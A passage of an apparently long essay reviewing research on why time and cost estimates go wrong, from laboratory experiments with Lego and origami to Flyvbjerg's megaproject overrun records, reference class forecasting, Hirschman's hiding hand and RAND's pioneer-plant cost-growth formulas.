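Outsiders were also much too optimistic in a Lego experiment that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe. Teams of two predicted that building a model would take 23 minutes of work, counting everyone's time, and it took 36. Teams of four predicted 30 minutes and took 53. Students from another university, who made predictions but didn't build the model, thought that four people would need less total work than two. The four-person teams needed 75 percent more work than they had predicted and 140 percent more than the outsiders had predicted. The outsiders had thought about the benefits of cooperation and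 largely ignored the work of coordinating four people.

The Lego result is a useful corrective because most experiments on time estimates study people working alone, while teams do most engineering. It also means a critic can't assume that being outside a project makes her estimate accurate, or even makes her more cautious than the people doing the work.

### Tasks that are new to the person

Two psychologists in San Diego tested the effect of novelty by asking 45 students to fold three origami rabbits, using diagrams and a finished rabbit as a guide. In a separate survey of 99 students at the same university, 77 percent had little or no experience of origami. Before starting, 23 of the 45 students predicted how long the folding would take. The other 22 estimated how long they had taken after finishing. The students took off their watches, the room had no clock, and the experimenter secretly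 timed them.

Students who had never done the task overestimated by a wide margin how long it would take them. The typical one predicted 20 minutes and finished in 11. Students who estimated the time just after finishing underestimated it, and the typical one guessed 10 minutes when the task had taken 13.5.

The psychologists had expected this. They thought people usually underestimate how long a task will take because they base their predictions on past tasks, which they remember as shorter than they were. Someone who has never done a task has no such memories, so he should have no tendency to underestimate it. But Kahneman and Tversky's account implied that he would underestimate it, because he has no experience to restrain his optimism.

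In a larger experiment, 544 students folded one, three or nine rabbits. Some of them then estimated how long this had taken, and others predicted how long three more rabbits would take. Half of the conditions also included a ten-minute wait, which the students spent reading famous speeches and rating pictures. Students who had folded one rabbit tended to overestimate. Those who had folded three tended to underestimate slightly, and those who had folded nine underestimated the most. Practice affected remembered and predicted times in the same way, and the wait made both very slightly shorter.

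Across all conditions, the students' memories of how long the task took were less accurate than their predictions. If they had ignored accurate memories, as the planning fallacy suggests, the memories should have been more accurate. The comparison isn't perfect, because the students who looked back estimated the time for one, three or nine rabbits, while those who looked ahead always estimated it for three.

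Practice made the predictions more accurate but also more optimistic. The average error fell from 2.9 minutes after one rabbit to 1.4 minutes after nine. Some of that drop came from students working faster, since three more rabbits took the beginners 5.5 minutes and the most practised students 3.5 minutes.

Piano players show a similar pattern. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study in which players predicted how long it would take them to play pieces from their own sheet music. Their predictions were 48 percent too high for pieces they had recently learned, 11 percent too high for pieces they knew well and 19 percent too low for pieces they knew extremely well. The pattern held for both beginners and players with an average of 11 years' experience.

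These results count against the idea that unfamiliarity alone makes people optimistic. However, folding origami rabbits was new only to the students. Someone else had already worked out and drawn every step, and nothing could interrupt the work. A new kind of engine has no such instructions, and its designer may not know that a step is missing. The students may also have guessed high because they knew that such experiments seldom last more than an hour and worked down from that generous limit.

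Other evidence points the opposite way. People who had never tried the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, were more optimistic about how long it would take than people with some experience. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen also report a study in which 35 software companies bid for the same project. The 17 companies that took part in a preliminary study of what the work involved bid about 70 percent more than the rest. Companies with experience of similar projects bid about 60 percent more than companies without it.

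In the software study, companies that knew less gave lower estimates, which fits the argument about surprises. A company that doesn't know what a project needs may leave whole activities out of its estimate, whereas a student with a page of diagrams is unlikely to overlook a fold. But a higher estimate is not always more accurate. When Jørgensen and colleagues hired seven companies to build the same software, the company with by far the lowest estimate, at 18 percent of the median, was the most competent. It finished on time and used the number of hours it had predicted.

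### Long tasks and divided tasks

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen reviewed studies of many kinds of task and found no general tendency to predict too little or too much time. Predictions were typically 20 to 30 percent too high or too low. Predictions for small software tasks were not optimistic overall, but software projects of at least 100 working hours had a median overrun of about 20 percent.

One possible reason that laboratory tasks show smaller overruns than real projects is that little can go wrong in a laboratory. Experiments also avoid the selection that makes chosen projects overrun, because every participant completes the task, however long they expect it to take. At home, someone who expects repainting her kitchen to take three weekends may never start.

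Whether people overestimate or underestimate a time also depends on what they stand to gain or lose. Waiters tend to exaggerate how long customers will wait for a table, because customers who wait longer than promised get angry. In an origami experiment, some people could win money for being among the fastest. They predicted shorter times than the others did, but took about as long.

Some overruns may come from a misunderstanding about what an estimate means. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe software developers who estimated a programming task and then said what they meant by their estimate. Thirty-seven percent meant the time the work would take if no unexpected problems arose. Another 27 percent meant the most likely time, 5 percent the median, and 9 percent a time they were very unlikely to exceed. The remaining 22 percent didn't know.

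It is also hard to tell whether people underestimate large tasks more than small ones. Suppose ten equally good workers do the same job and each predicts 100 hours. Some have bad luck and take 130 hours, while others take 70. A researcher who measures the size of a job by the hours it took will conclude that large jobs overrun and small ones finish early, even though all ten jobs were the same. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen compared 13 studies of the question. All seven that measured size by actual time or cost found that people underestimated larger tasks more, while those that used predicted time or budget found little or no underestimation of larger tasks.

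Experimenters can avoid this problem by setting the size of the task themselves. People who predicted how long it would take to count stacks of paper were more optimistic about the larger stacks. But what people treat as large seems to depend on what else they have seen. In another experiment, people watched a circle on a screen and then tried to reproduce how long it had stayed there. When 847 milliseconds was the longest interval in the set, their reproductions of it were too short. A week later, when it was the shortest in a different set, they were too long. People seem to have moved their answers towards the middle of each set. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen say that nobody knows whether the same habit contributes to overruns on large projects, which last millions of times longer.

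Splitting a task into parts usually raises people's estimates of how long it will take, which is an improvement only if the original estimates were too low. In one experiment, people expected to need 8.5 minutes to format a document, while people who had read a list of what the job involved, such as italics and special characters, expected to need 13. In an experiment with office tasks, people who predicted each task separately overestimated the time by 9–10 percent, compared with 2–5 percent for people who predicted three tasks together. In another experiment, where people tended to underestimate the time, splitting the task reduced the error from 13–26 percent to 0–8 percent.

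Wiese and colleagues review other attempts to correct optimism, which have had mixed results. Splitting a task helps less if it has few parts, the parts are easy or the work is far in the future. A detailed plan sometimes makes people more optimistic, perhaps because they imagine the steps going smoothly and don't allow for interruptions. In four experiments by Wiese and colleagues, planning backwards from the finished task to the present led people to predict later completion dates. In the one experiment that also recorded when people finished, planning backwards made their predictions less biased.

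Asking people directly what might go wrong has not worked reliably either. Some people who had to list many reasons for failure became more optimistic. They may have struggled to think of the last few reasons and taken that as a sign that failure was unlikely. But being unable to think of more obstacles may be only weak evidence that the project has few. Splitting a task into parts has a similar limit, because people can't estimate the time for parts they don't know about.

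### Planning a whole solution before trying it

A writer on AI safety tried an informal exercise with *Baba Is You*, a computer game in which the player pushes words around to change the rules of each level. Players normally learn by moving things and seeing what happens. In the exercise, they had to write a complete plan for a level before making any moves, and aim for it to work the first time.

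Players new to the game managed the first couple of levels, which mostly teach the rules, but got stuck on harder ones. Several times, players said aloud that some assumption had to be true or the level would be impossible. They said they wouldn't normally have thought it likely, but gave it a probability of around 70 percent. Their plans failed far more often than that figure implied. The writer thought that people who propose ways to align AI make the same mistake when they treat an assumption as likely because their plan needs it.

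Readers pointed out that the players knew each level had a solution. So if a player had ruled out every plan but one, whatever that plan assumed had to be true. The players went wrong because they had ruled out much less than they thought. An engineer who reasons this way about a new machine can make the same mistake, and can also be wrong to assume that a solution exists.

Puzzle designers also choose solutions that players won't expect. One reader thought that first plans would succeed much more often in a game about building bridges, where the player faces only the laws of physics. The same reader considered the puzzle a fair comparison for computer security, where opponents search for weaknesses the designer missed.

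Another objection was that the exercise could support the opposite conclusion, because people who reason badly about unfamiliar problems should distrust arguments that AI will go wrong as well as plans for making it go right. A reader replied that the two don't deserve equal distrust in cryptography, where amateurs' new systems nearly always turn out to be flawed. A secure system needs every part to be right, like a rocket with ten necessary steps, and the reader thought that an alignment plan does too.

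One reader suggested adding levels that have no solution and letting players write a proof of impossibility instead of a plan. The thesis, tutorial, Lego and origami experiments had no equivalent of these levels, because people already knew all the tasks could be done. Those experiments measured how late people finish, so they don't show how often people confidently attempt something that turns out to be impossible.

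## Cost, schedule and benefit records of large projects

Experiments on tasks that take hours or days, such as folding paper or finishing an essay, can't show how well people estimate a dam or railway that takes ten years to build. Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher at Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, has spent decades collecting the estimated and actual costs of large projects. His records are the main evidence for the common belief that such projects nearly always cost more than planned.

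### What the records measure

*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) describes a database of more than 16,000 projects of 23 types. The researchers can compare estimated and actual costs on the same basis for 11,011 of them, in 126 countries. They took the figures from the owners' accounts and written sources such as auditors' reports, and left out interviews and newspaper articles, which they consider unreliable.

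Researchers measure an overrun by removing inflation and dividing the final cost by the estimate that decision makers had when they committed to the project. The choice of estimate can greatly change the result. Suppose a city council approves a tram line at $500 million, signs a construction contract for $600 million two years later, and ends up paying $660 million, all adjusted for inflation. The overrun is 32 percent against the approved estimate and 10 percent against the contract.

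Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argued that measuring overruns from the approved estimate may inflate them, and preferred to measure from the contract price. In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018), Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues replied that the contract price is right for judging the builders, but can't show whether the council knew what the tram would cost when it voted. The approved estimate is also better for judging whether a project was harder than expected, because some surprises come up during design. Its drawback is that the people who produce it often want the council to approve the project.

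Flyvbjerg and his co-authors include every project for which they can get reliable figures, so the sample isn't random, and they think this makes overruns look smaller than they are. Organisations that keep good records probably also manage their projects better, and a manager whose project went badly has a reason not to share its accounts. On the other hand, the database includes only projects that somebody chose to build, so the optimizer's curse may account for part of the overruns.

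### Projects that overrun and projects that don't

The 2026 figures for some of the 23 types are:

| Type of project | Projects | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 4% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Pipelines | 437 | 14% | 10% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Bridges | 61 | 26% | 21% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
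| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 42% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

People often quote a single average cost overrun for all projects, and that average depends heavily on which projects the researchers happened to collect. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* gives an average of 62 percent, from a book Flyvbjerg co-wrote, and adds that 91.5 percent of projects go over budget, finish late or both. In the 2026 data, the average is about 51 percent, and only about half of the projects cost more than their estimate. Nearly half of the projects in the 2026 data are IT projects, and without them the average falls to about 31 percent.

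The differences between project types are more informative. Solar farm planners are presumably no less prone to optimism than nuclear plant planners, yet their budgets are almost exactly right on average. Adding 50 percent to every estimate would set aside far too much for a solar farm and far too little for a nuclear plant. A forecaster therefore has to know what kind of project it is before predicting how much surprises will add to its cost.

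Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou attribute the differences to modularity, the use of many copies of the same part to build something. A solar farm repeats one panel thousands of times, so a crew that has a problem installing the tenth panel can avoid that problem on the rest. A nuclear plant is mostly designed for one site, so its builders meet many problems for the first time. In the data, four modular types (solar, transmission, wind and pipelines) overran by 12 percent on average, compared with 54 percent for everything else.

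This comparison is weaker than it looks. The researchers had no way to measure modularity, so they ranked all 23 types by overrun and then argued that the four with the smallest overruns were the modular ones, which guaranteed that the modular group would have a smaller average overrun. The cutoff between pipelines, at 14 percent, and roads, at 15 percent, also looks arbitrary. The types differ in more than their design, too. A city competing to host the Olympics has more reason to understate the cost than a company that buys solar panels with its own money.

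### A few projects with enormous overruns

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, looked more closely at software and computer systems. They asked 367 firms for their records, and 29 agreed. About half of the data came from American government agencies through freedom of information requests. They had an estimated and an actual cost for 4,677 projects.

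On average, these IT projects cost 1.8 times their estimates, but the median project cost what was estimated, and about as many came in under budget as over. Bernhardsson's much smaller set of software tasks had almost the same mean and median as these projects. A small number of projects with very large overruns produced the high average. The worst was a job to customise a workflow program, which had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000. Because each project counts equally in the average, this one job raised the average overrun of all 4,677 projects by about six percentage points.

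The ratios above 2 roughly follow a power law, a curve on which extreme values become rarer only slowly. Its usual formula gives the share of projects whose ratio of actual to estimated cost is greater than x, among those whose ratio is greater than some starting value x₀:

P(ratio > x) = (x₀/x)^α

The number α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. Each time x doubles, the share of projects beyond it is multiplied by 2^(−α). In the 2022 data, α is about 1.3, so each doubling leaves about 41 percent of the previous share. Of 100 projects that cost more than twice their estimate, about 41 cost more than four times as much as estimated and about 16 more than eight times.

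The tail index α also determines whether the curve has a finite mean. Projects can be grouped into bands by their ratio, from two to four, four to eight, and so on. With an α of 1.3, each band has ratios twice as large as the band before but only 0.41 times as many projects, so it adds about 0.81 times as much to the mean. These shrinking amounts add up to a finite total. With an α of 0.92, each band has 0.53 times as many projects and adds 1.06 times as much, so the total grows without limit and the mean is infinite. The mean is finite only if α is above 1. Between 1 and 2 the variance is still infinite, and an average of past projects converges very slowly.

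Researchers report α using two conventions. The 2022 paper gives an α of 2.3, which is the exponent of the probability density and describes how common ratios near x are. The exponent for the share of projects with ratios above x is always one lower, which gives the 1.3 used above. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, compared all 23 project types using the second convention, and IT was the only one with an α of 1 or less. Percival, in *When IT Projects Go Wild*, gives their figure for IT as 0.92. The comparable values for the two papers are therefore 1.3 and 0.92.

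The estimate of α also depends on where the tail starts. After conversion to the same convention, the 2022 data give an α of 2.2 for all projects that went over budget and 1.3 for those that cost more than twice their estimated cost. They give an α below 1 if the tail starts anywhere from about 7 to 19 times the estimated cost. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), a review of such curves, lists IT overruns among the examples whose tail index can be 1 or less. That is true of the most extreme IT projects, but the 2022 paper's main estimate is above 1.

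Any list of finished projects has a finite average overrun, but if the fitted curve has an infinite mean, that average may jump whenever another project with an extreme overrun is added. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou report an α of 0.97 for all the projects outside their modular group and conclude that such projects have infinite risk, but this estimate may not describe roads or railways well. More than half of those projects are IT projects, and when researchers pool projects with different tails, the fattest tail dominates the extremes.

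By Percival's figures, 41 percent of IT projects went over budget, compared with 97 percent of nuclear plants. The 18 percent of IT projects that went more than 50 percent over budget overran by an average of 453 percent. Since the average overrun for all IT projects is 73 percent, the other 82 percent of projects must have cost about 12 percent less than estimated on average.

One possible cause of the extreme cases is that the parts of a computer system depend on one another. If a payroll program starts storing dates in a new format, every program that reads its data may break, and repairing those may break others. In a computer simulation, Flyvbjerg and colleagues showed that such chain reactions can produce a few enormous overruns among many small ones. In the 2025 comparison they suggested two more causes, custom design and hasty decisions at the start. Others had already blamed the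 youth of the field, the difficulty of seeing software progress, unclear goals and resistance from users. The 2025 data neither confirm nor rule out those explanations.

### Optimism, deception or honest error

Researchers disagree about why so many estimates are too low. Some of their explanations don't give a forecaster who has no stake in a project any reason to expect her own estimate to be too low.

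Some promoters deliberately understate costs to get projects approved, which Flyvbjerg calls strategic misrepresentation. His *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (2016) quotes Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, on a transport terminal that was about $300 million over budget. Brown wrote that in civic projects "the first budget is really just a down payment", because nothing would ever get approved if people knew the real cost. When promoters understate a budget this way, the work isn't harder than they privately expected. A neutral forecaster should distrust their figures, but she doesn't need to raise her own estimate because of such overruns.

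Planners make the same error honestly when optimism bias leads them into the planning fallacy. A neutral forecaster can make it too if she starts from the promoter's plan and goes through it step by step. But she can also overcorrect, as the observers did in predicting when students would finish the computer tutorial.

Love and Lavagnon Ika, another project management researcher, are among those who put more weight on error. They argue that large projects are complex, their scope changes and people's foresight is limited. They also point out that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic. If they are right, a neutral forecaster who works from the same drawings as the builders will tend to make the same mistakes, because she doesn't know about hidden problems such as bad rock either. This explanation comes closest to the claim that unknown obstacles make projects harder than even an honest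 outsider expects.

Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2019), in *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, reject honest error as the main cause of cost overruns. They studied 274 hydroelectric dams around the world for a Canadian inquiry into one in Labrador. They argue that honest errors should produce overestimates as often as underestimates, but 77 percent of the dams went over budget. They add that honest forecasters would have learned from their mistakes, but overruns on dams had not shrunk in 60 years.

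The first argument fails if planners honestly state the most likely cost, because actual costs usually exceed it when the distribution of costs is skewed upward. If dam costs followed a lognormal distribution with a sigma of about 0.53, 70 percent of dams would go over budget, with a median overrun of 32 percent and a mean of 52 percent. The real dams had the same median overrun but a mean of 96 percent. Skewed costs could therefore explain the typical overrun without any bias, but not the whole average. The lack of improvement is harder to excuse, because planners could have learned from past overruns that the most likely cost was a poor basis for a budget.

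The two sides also disagree about what counts as a cause. In 2004, an Ontario power company approved a ten-kilometre tunnel near Niagara Falls, with a reserve meant to give the tunnelling contract a 90 percent chance of staying within budget and on time. The rock was worse than expected, the boring machine advanced about 6 metres a day instead of 14.6, and the tunnel opened 42 months late. The company blamed the rock. Flyvbjerg and Budzier reply that planners know rock can be bad, so the real cause is that they allowed too little for it. Both accounts can be true, but one overrun isn't enough to show that the reserve was too small, because even an adequate reserve of this kind should be exceeded on one tunnel in ten.

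Ika, Love and Jeffrey Pinto argued in 2022 that bias and error together explain overruns better than either does alone. A forecaster who knows how much similar projects overran can correct for any mixture of the two without knowing why they overran.

### Reference class forecasting

Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. His and Budzier's example for the Muskrat Falls inquiry has three steps.

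The forecaster begins by choosing past projects that resemble the new one, preferably at least 20 or 30. Flyvbjerg and Budzier considered using only Canadian dams, whose average overrun was 41 percent, compared with 99 percent elsewhere. They used all the dams in their data instead, because only 19 were Canadian and the difference in overruns was not statistically significant.

She then sorts the overruns from smallest to largest. About half of the dams overran by 40 percent or less, and about 80 percent by 100 percent or less.

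Finally, she raises the estimate for the new project by an amount that depends on how sure she wants to be of staying within budget. A 50 percent chance required an uplift of 34 percent, and an 80 percent chance required 104 percent. If engineers expect a dam to cost $1 billion, a government would budget $1.34 billion for a 50 percent chance and $2.04 billion for an 80 percent chance. She can adjust these figures if she has good evidence that the new dam is riskier or safer than the others.

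The procedure allows for unforeseen events because the final costs of the old dams include the effects of whatever went unexpectedly wrong or right. But if the forecaster measures past overruns against the construction contract and applies them to an estimate made years before any contract, the uplift will be too small. If the engineers have already added money for particular risks, a full uplift may count those risks twice. The British Treasury, which introduced such uplifts in 2003, therefore advises planners to reduce them as they identify specific risks.

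Flyvbjerg and Budzier say that organisations with many projects often budget each one for even odds of an overrun, expecting savings on some to cover overruns on others. This doesn't work when overruns are as lopsided as those on dams. If a ministry gave each of a hundred dams a 34 percent uplift and the dams overran by the usual average of 96 percent, it would need about 46 percent more money than it had set aside. It should budget for the mean overrun, which Flyvbjerg and Budzier recommend using to decide whether a project is worth its cost.

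Even the mean overrun is unreliable because it includes one dam, at Višegrad in Bosnia, that overran by 5,142 percent. Without that dam, the average would be about 77 percent.

The choice of class can matter more than any other step in the procedure. Half of the Canadian dams stayed within budget, so a class of only Canadian dams would have required almost no uplift for even odds of doing so, instead of 34 percent. The lack of a significant difference doesn't settle which class is better, because a sample of 19 dams can reveal only the largest differences. A narrower class resembles the new project more closely, so its figure is more likely to apply, but the figure is less steady because it rests on fewer cases.

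*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 papers on the method. Most of the comparisons it describes favour reference class forecasting. In a study of building projects in Turkey, the method gave the most accurate forecasts early on, but other statistical methods did better once the design was finished. For transport projects in Britain and the United States, it was more accurate than Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of possible costs from the planners' guesses about each risk. Researchers in Iceland, however, saw no clear reason to adopt it for transport projects, perhaps because the existing estimates there were fairly accurate.

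Cantarelli and colleagues do not take a side on whether bias causes overruns, and say the science is far from settled. They also report the criticism that the method corrects the total without explaining what went wrong. This criticism matters more to a manager who wants to prevent the next overrun than to an outsider who only wants a good forecast.

Planners often resist the method because they think their project is different. In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) define the term as the tendency of planners and managers to see their decisions as one of a kind. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, a study of more than 1,300 IT projects, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025) found no correlation between how unusual managers thought a project was and how unusual it actually was. However, projects that managers considered unique tended to perform worse. This may be because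 managers who think nobody has done anything similar don't look for lessons from other projects, but the correlation doesn't prove it. Some projects really are new, but it is risky to ignore past cases for that reason.

### Hirschman's hiding hand

In 1967 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people underestimate the difficulties of a project but also underestimate their own ingenuity by about as much. In his view, they would never have started if they had known about the difficulties, but once they are in trouble, they find solutions they could not have predicted. He called this the "Hiding Hand", because something seemed to hide the difficulties from planners for their own good.

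One of his examples was a paper mill at Karnaphuli, in what is now Bangladesh, built to use the nearby bamboo forests. Soon after it opened, 85 percent of the bamboo flowered and died, as some species do at long intervals. The managers imported pulp, collected bamboo from other parts of the country, used timber and looked for faster-growing species. The new supplies cost more, but the mill survived and no longer depended on a single source. Both the loss of the bamboo, which made the project harder, and the other sources of pulp, which made it easier, were unknown unknowns.

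Hirschman based the idea on 11 projects financed by the World Bank. Flyvbjerg pointed out in a 2016 paper that the sample was very small and not neutral. Hirschman admitted in private that he had wanted to emphasise unexpected successes. According to his own field notes, many of the managers he interviewed thought their projects had failed.

Flyvbjerg tested the idea on 2,062 infrastructure projects in 104 countries. He reasoned that if ingenuity usually makes up for difficulty, benefits should exceed their forecasts by more than costs exceed theirs. In all eight types of project, average costs were higher than forecast and average benefits were lower. Rail projects, for example, cost 40 percent more than estimated on average and carried 34 percent fewer passengers than forecast. He concluded that Hirschman's pattern is the exception and that its opposite, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein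 called the hiding hand's "evil twin", occurs in 80 percent of projects.

The 80 percent share can only come from the 327 projects that had figures for both costs and benefits. Flyvbjerg also counts a project as a case of the evil twin whenever its costs exceed the forecast by more than its benefits do. A bridge that cost 10 percent more than forecast and carried 9 percent more traffic would count, though few people would call it a failure. Still, the average shortfall in benefits seriously undermines Hirschman's claim that his principle typically applies.

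Flyvbjerg did find projects that fit Hirschman's description. The Great Belt bridge in Denmark cost 45 percent more than estimated, but its benefits were 90 percent above the forecast. A German light-rail line from Karlsruhe to Bretten cost 78 percent more than estimated, and its benefits were 158 percent above the forecast.

Hirschman had also expected planners to learn from their troubles and judge later projects better. Flyvbjerg found no clear trend in cost overruns among 1,271 projects that opened between 1927 and 2011, but among the 327 with complete figures, overruns shrank by about half a percent a year.

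Several scholars objected to the test. Sunstein and Jeremy Adelman, Hirschman's biographer, told Flyvbjerg that Hirschman was describing something that can happen, not a law to test with statistics. In *The Hiding Hand*, Room (2018) accepts that Hirschman presented the argument poorly but thinks Flyvbjerg dismissed it too quickly. Ika objected that Flyvbjerg had mixed up infrastructure with development projects, ignored unintended consequences and counted only first-year benefits. A railway may take years to attract passengers, and a dam may supply power for decades. Ika tested 161 World Bank projects himself, checking whether the ones that managers had struggled to deliver proved useful anyway. He found Hirschman's pattern in 13 percent of them and the evil twin in 3 percent.

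In *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects*, Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins (2023) tried to avoid the problem with first-year benefits. They valued 40 years of electricity from each of 43 dams at what it would have cost to generate the same amount with fossil fuels. On average, the dams cost 1.55 times their estimates and produced 1.81 times their forecast benefits. This supports Hirschman by Flyvbjerg's own method of comparing averages, although the difference was only weakly significant.

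A third of the dams went well over budget but were still worth more than they cost, and another 21 percent went well over budget and weren't. The first group gained about $11.3 billion in total, while the second lost about $2.3 billion. The Chukha dam in Bhutan cost 159 percent more than estimated because of unexpected geology, yet its benefits still exceeded its costs.

These results don't show that ingenuity made up for the dams' cost overruns. A dam expected to be worth three times its cost can overrun by 100 percent and still be worth building, even if nobody finds a better way to build or run it. The measured benefits also depend on fuel prices, so a rise in the price of oil makes an existing dam more valuable. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins add that the World Bank probably appraises its projects more carefully than most lenders, so other dams may do worse.

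Benefits are a poor measure of problem-solving in Flyvbjerg's test too. The number of passengers on a new railway depends on fares, jobs and where people live, and promoters have a reason to exaggerate it in their forecasts. If an engineer finds a cheap way to stop a tunnel from leaking, the tunnel will cost less, but the railway won't attract more passengers. The final cost figures therefore already include any savings from engineers' ideas. The rail projects still cost 40 percent more than their approved estimates, so any such savings were too small to offset the obstacles and the low estimates.

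## Records of first-of-a-kind plants and systems

Most of the roads, railways and dams in Flyvbjerg's database use technology familiar to engineers, so their overruns can't show how much novelty adds to an overrun. The US Department of Energy needed to know this in the late 1970s because cost estimates for synthetic fuel plants, which make liquid fuel from materials such as coal and shale, kept rising. It hired RAND, an American research institute, to find out why. Too few of these plants existed for a statistical study, so RAND looked at similar chemical, refinery and mineral plants.

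### The Pioneer Plants Study

*Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) draws on confidential records of 44 plants from 34 firms. Most of the plants used some technology that nobody had tried at commercial scale, and a few were standard designs included for comparison. Forty of the 44 plants had usable cost records, with 106 estimates made at up to five stages.

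The researchers converted every figure to 1980 dollars and removed the errors that no estimator could have avoided. These came from unexpected inflation, later regulations, strikes, bad weather and owners' decisions to change a plant's size or products. Managers often blamed overruns on such events, but together they explained only about a quarter of the average shortfall. The rest is what the study calls cost growth:

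| When the firm made the estimate | Number of estimates | Average share of actual cost | One standard deviation either side | Range that estimators usually assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During research | 7 | 49% | 27–72% | 60–140% |
| Before the project was fully defined | 18 | 62% | 40–85% | 70–130% |
| After project definition | 30 | 78% | 63–92% | 80–120% |
| With engineering at least 30% done | 27 | 83% | 71–95% | 90–110% |
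| With engineering nearly finished | 24 | 93% | 85–101% | 95–105% |

The plant with the largest overrun cost more than five times its estimate, and the one furthest under its estimate cost about a tenth less. Estimators had usually set money aside for the difficulties they knew about. The problems they missed almost always made the design more expensive, for example by requiring an extra unit to remove impurities or a costlier metal to resist corrosion.

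If every estimate had been 49 percent of the final cost, the average overrun would be 104 percent, since 1 divided by 0.49 is 2.04. When estimates vary around a 49 percent average, the average overrun is higher, and it rises as they vary more. Suppose one plant's estimate was 26 percent of its cost and another's was 72 percent. The average share is still 49 percent, but the first plant overran by 285 percent and the second by 39 percent, an average of 162 percent. Merrow and colleagues divided estimates by costs partly to stop a few terrible estimates from dominating the results. Flyvbjerg's averages divide costs by estimates, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

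### Predicting cost growth

Merrow and colleagues then looked for features of a plant that predicted how far its estimates would fall short. They used regression, a method that finds the weight for each feature that best fits the data, and settled on five features:

- N, the percentage of the estimated cost that went on technology unproven in commercial use
- I, how much trouble impurities caused during development, on a scale from 0 to 5
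- S, the number of linked process steps in the plant
- C, the percentage of three easily forgotten items that the estimate covered: land, initial stocks and the wages of staff before opening
- D, how poorly defined the project was, on a scale from 2 to 8, which combined the amount of engineering done with the quality of information about the site

Their formula for the ratio of estimated to actual cost was:

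Ratio = 1.122 − 0.00297N − 0.02125I − 0.01137S + 0.00111C − 0.0401D

The weight on D rose from 0.0401 to 0.0636 when the process was still in research and development, so vague plans did more damage when the technology was also immature.

Take a hypothetical plant, close to the study's average in most respects, whose owner has an early estimate of $100 million:

| Feature | Value | Effect on the ratio |
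|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 1.122 |
| Unproven technology | 30% of the cost | −0.089 |
| Impurities | 2 out of 5 | −0.043 |
| Process steps | 6 | −0.068 |
| Forgettable items covered | 1 of 3 | +0.037 |
| Project definition, process still in research | 6 | −0.382 |
| Predicted ratio | | 0.577 |

Dividing $100 million by 0.577 gives a predicted cost of $173 million. The formula's typical error was 0.083, which puts the likely range at about $151 million to $202 million. A standard plant with the same number of steps, equally vague plans, no new technology and no trouble with impurities would have a ratio of 0.85, so a $100 million estimate would give a predicted cost of $118 million.

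If the standard plant is estimated at $150 million and the new one at $100 million, the new plant looks a third cheaper. After correction, the standard plant costs about $176 million and the new one about $173 million, so the advantage almost disappears. Merrow and colleagues warned that uncorrected comparisons favour whichever technology is least developed. They did not conclude that firms should avoid new technology, since a plant can cost far more than its estimate and still be cheaper than the one it replaces.

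The formula explained 83 percent of the variation in the ratios. Its predictions were within 5 percentage points of the true ratio for 47 percent of the estimates, and within 17 points for all of them. By itself, new technology's share of the cost accounted for about 28 percent of the variation, while the amount of engineering done accounted for about 42 percent. Many early estimates were too low because the firm hadn't chosen a site and assumed an ideal one, which can also happen with an ordinary plant.

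The formula would probably be less accurate on new plants than these figures suggest. The researchers tested many features on the same 106 estimates that they used to measure its accuracy, and several estimates often came from one plant. Engineers also rated the impurity problems after the plants were finished, when they knew which plants had gone badly. Merrow and colleagues urged firms to fit a similar formula to their own records instead of relying on these exact weights. RAND still meant people to apply the results in advance, and *Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual* (Horvath, 1983) explains how to gather the necessary information for a new plant.

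### Plants that ran below capacity

A plant can stay within its budget and still not work properly. Firms usually assumed that a plant would produce 85 to 95 percent of its design output, with the rest lost to maintenance. Of the 43 plants with production records, 22 were still below 85 percent in the second six months after start-up. Nearly a quarter produced half their design output or less, and firms permanently lowered their expectations for many of those.

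Lost output can cost more than a construction overrun. In the study's example, a $1.6 billion shale oil plant running at 85 percent of capacity could earn a 15 percent return by selling oil at under $40 a barrel. At 50 percent of capacity, it would have to charge more than $60 to earn the same return.

The nine plants with no new process steps averaged 94 percent of their design output, and the others averaged 66 percent. A second formula, based on four features, explained 90 percent of the variation in output. Each new step reduced output by about 10 percentage points, and plants that handled solids lost another 18. Output was also lower when waste had been hard to deal with during development, or when engineers had to calculate the flows of heat and material from theory because they had no data from earlier plants.

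The formula predicts that the hypothetical $100 million plant will reach 75 percent of design output if it processes liquids, has two new steps, rates 2 out of 5 for waste problems and has earlier data for half of its flow calculations. If it processes solids instead, the prediction drops to 57 percent.

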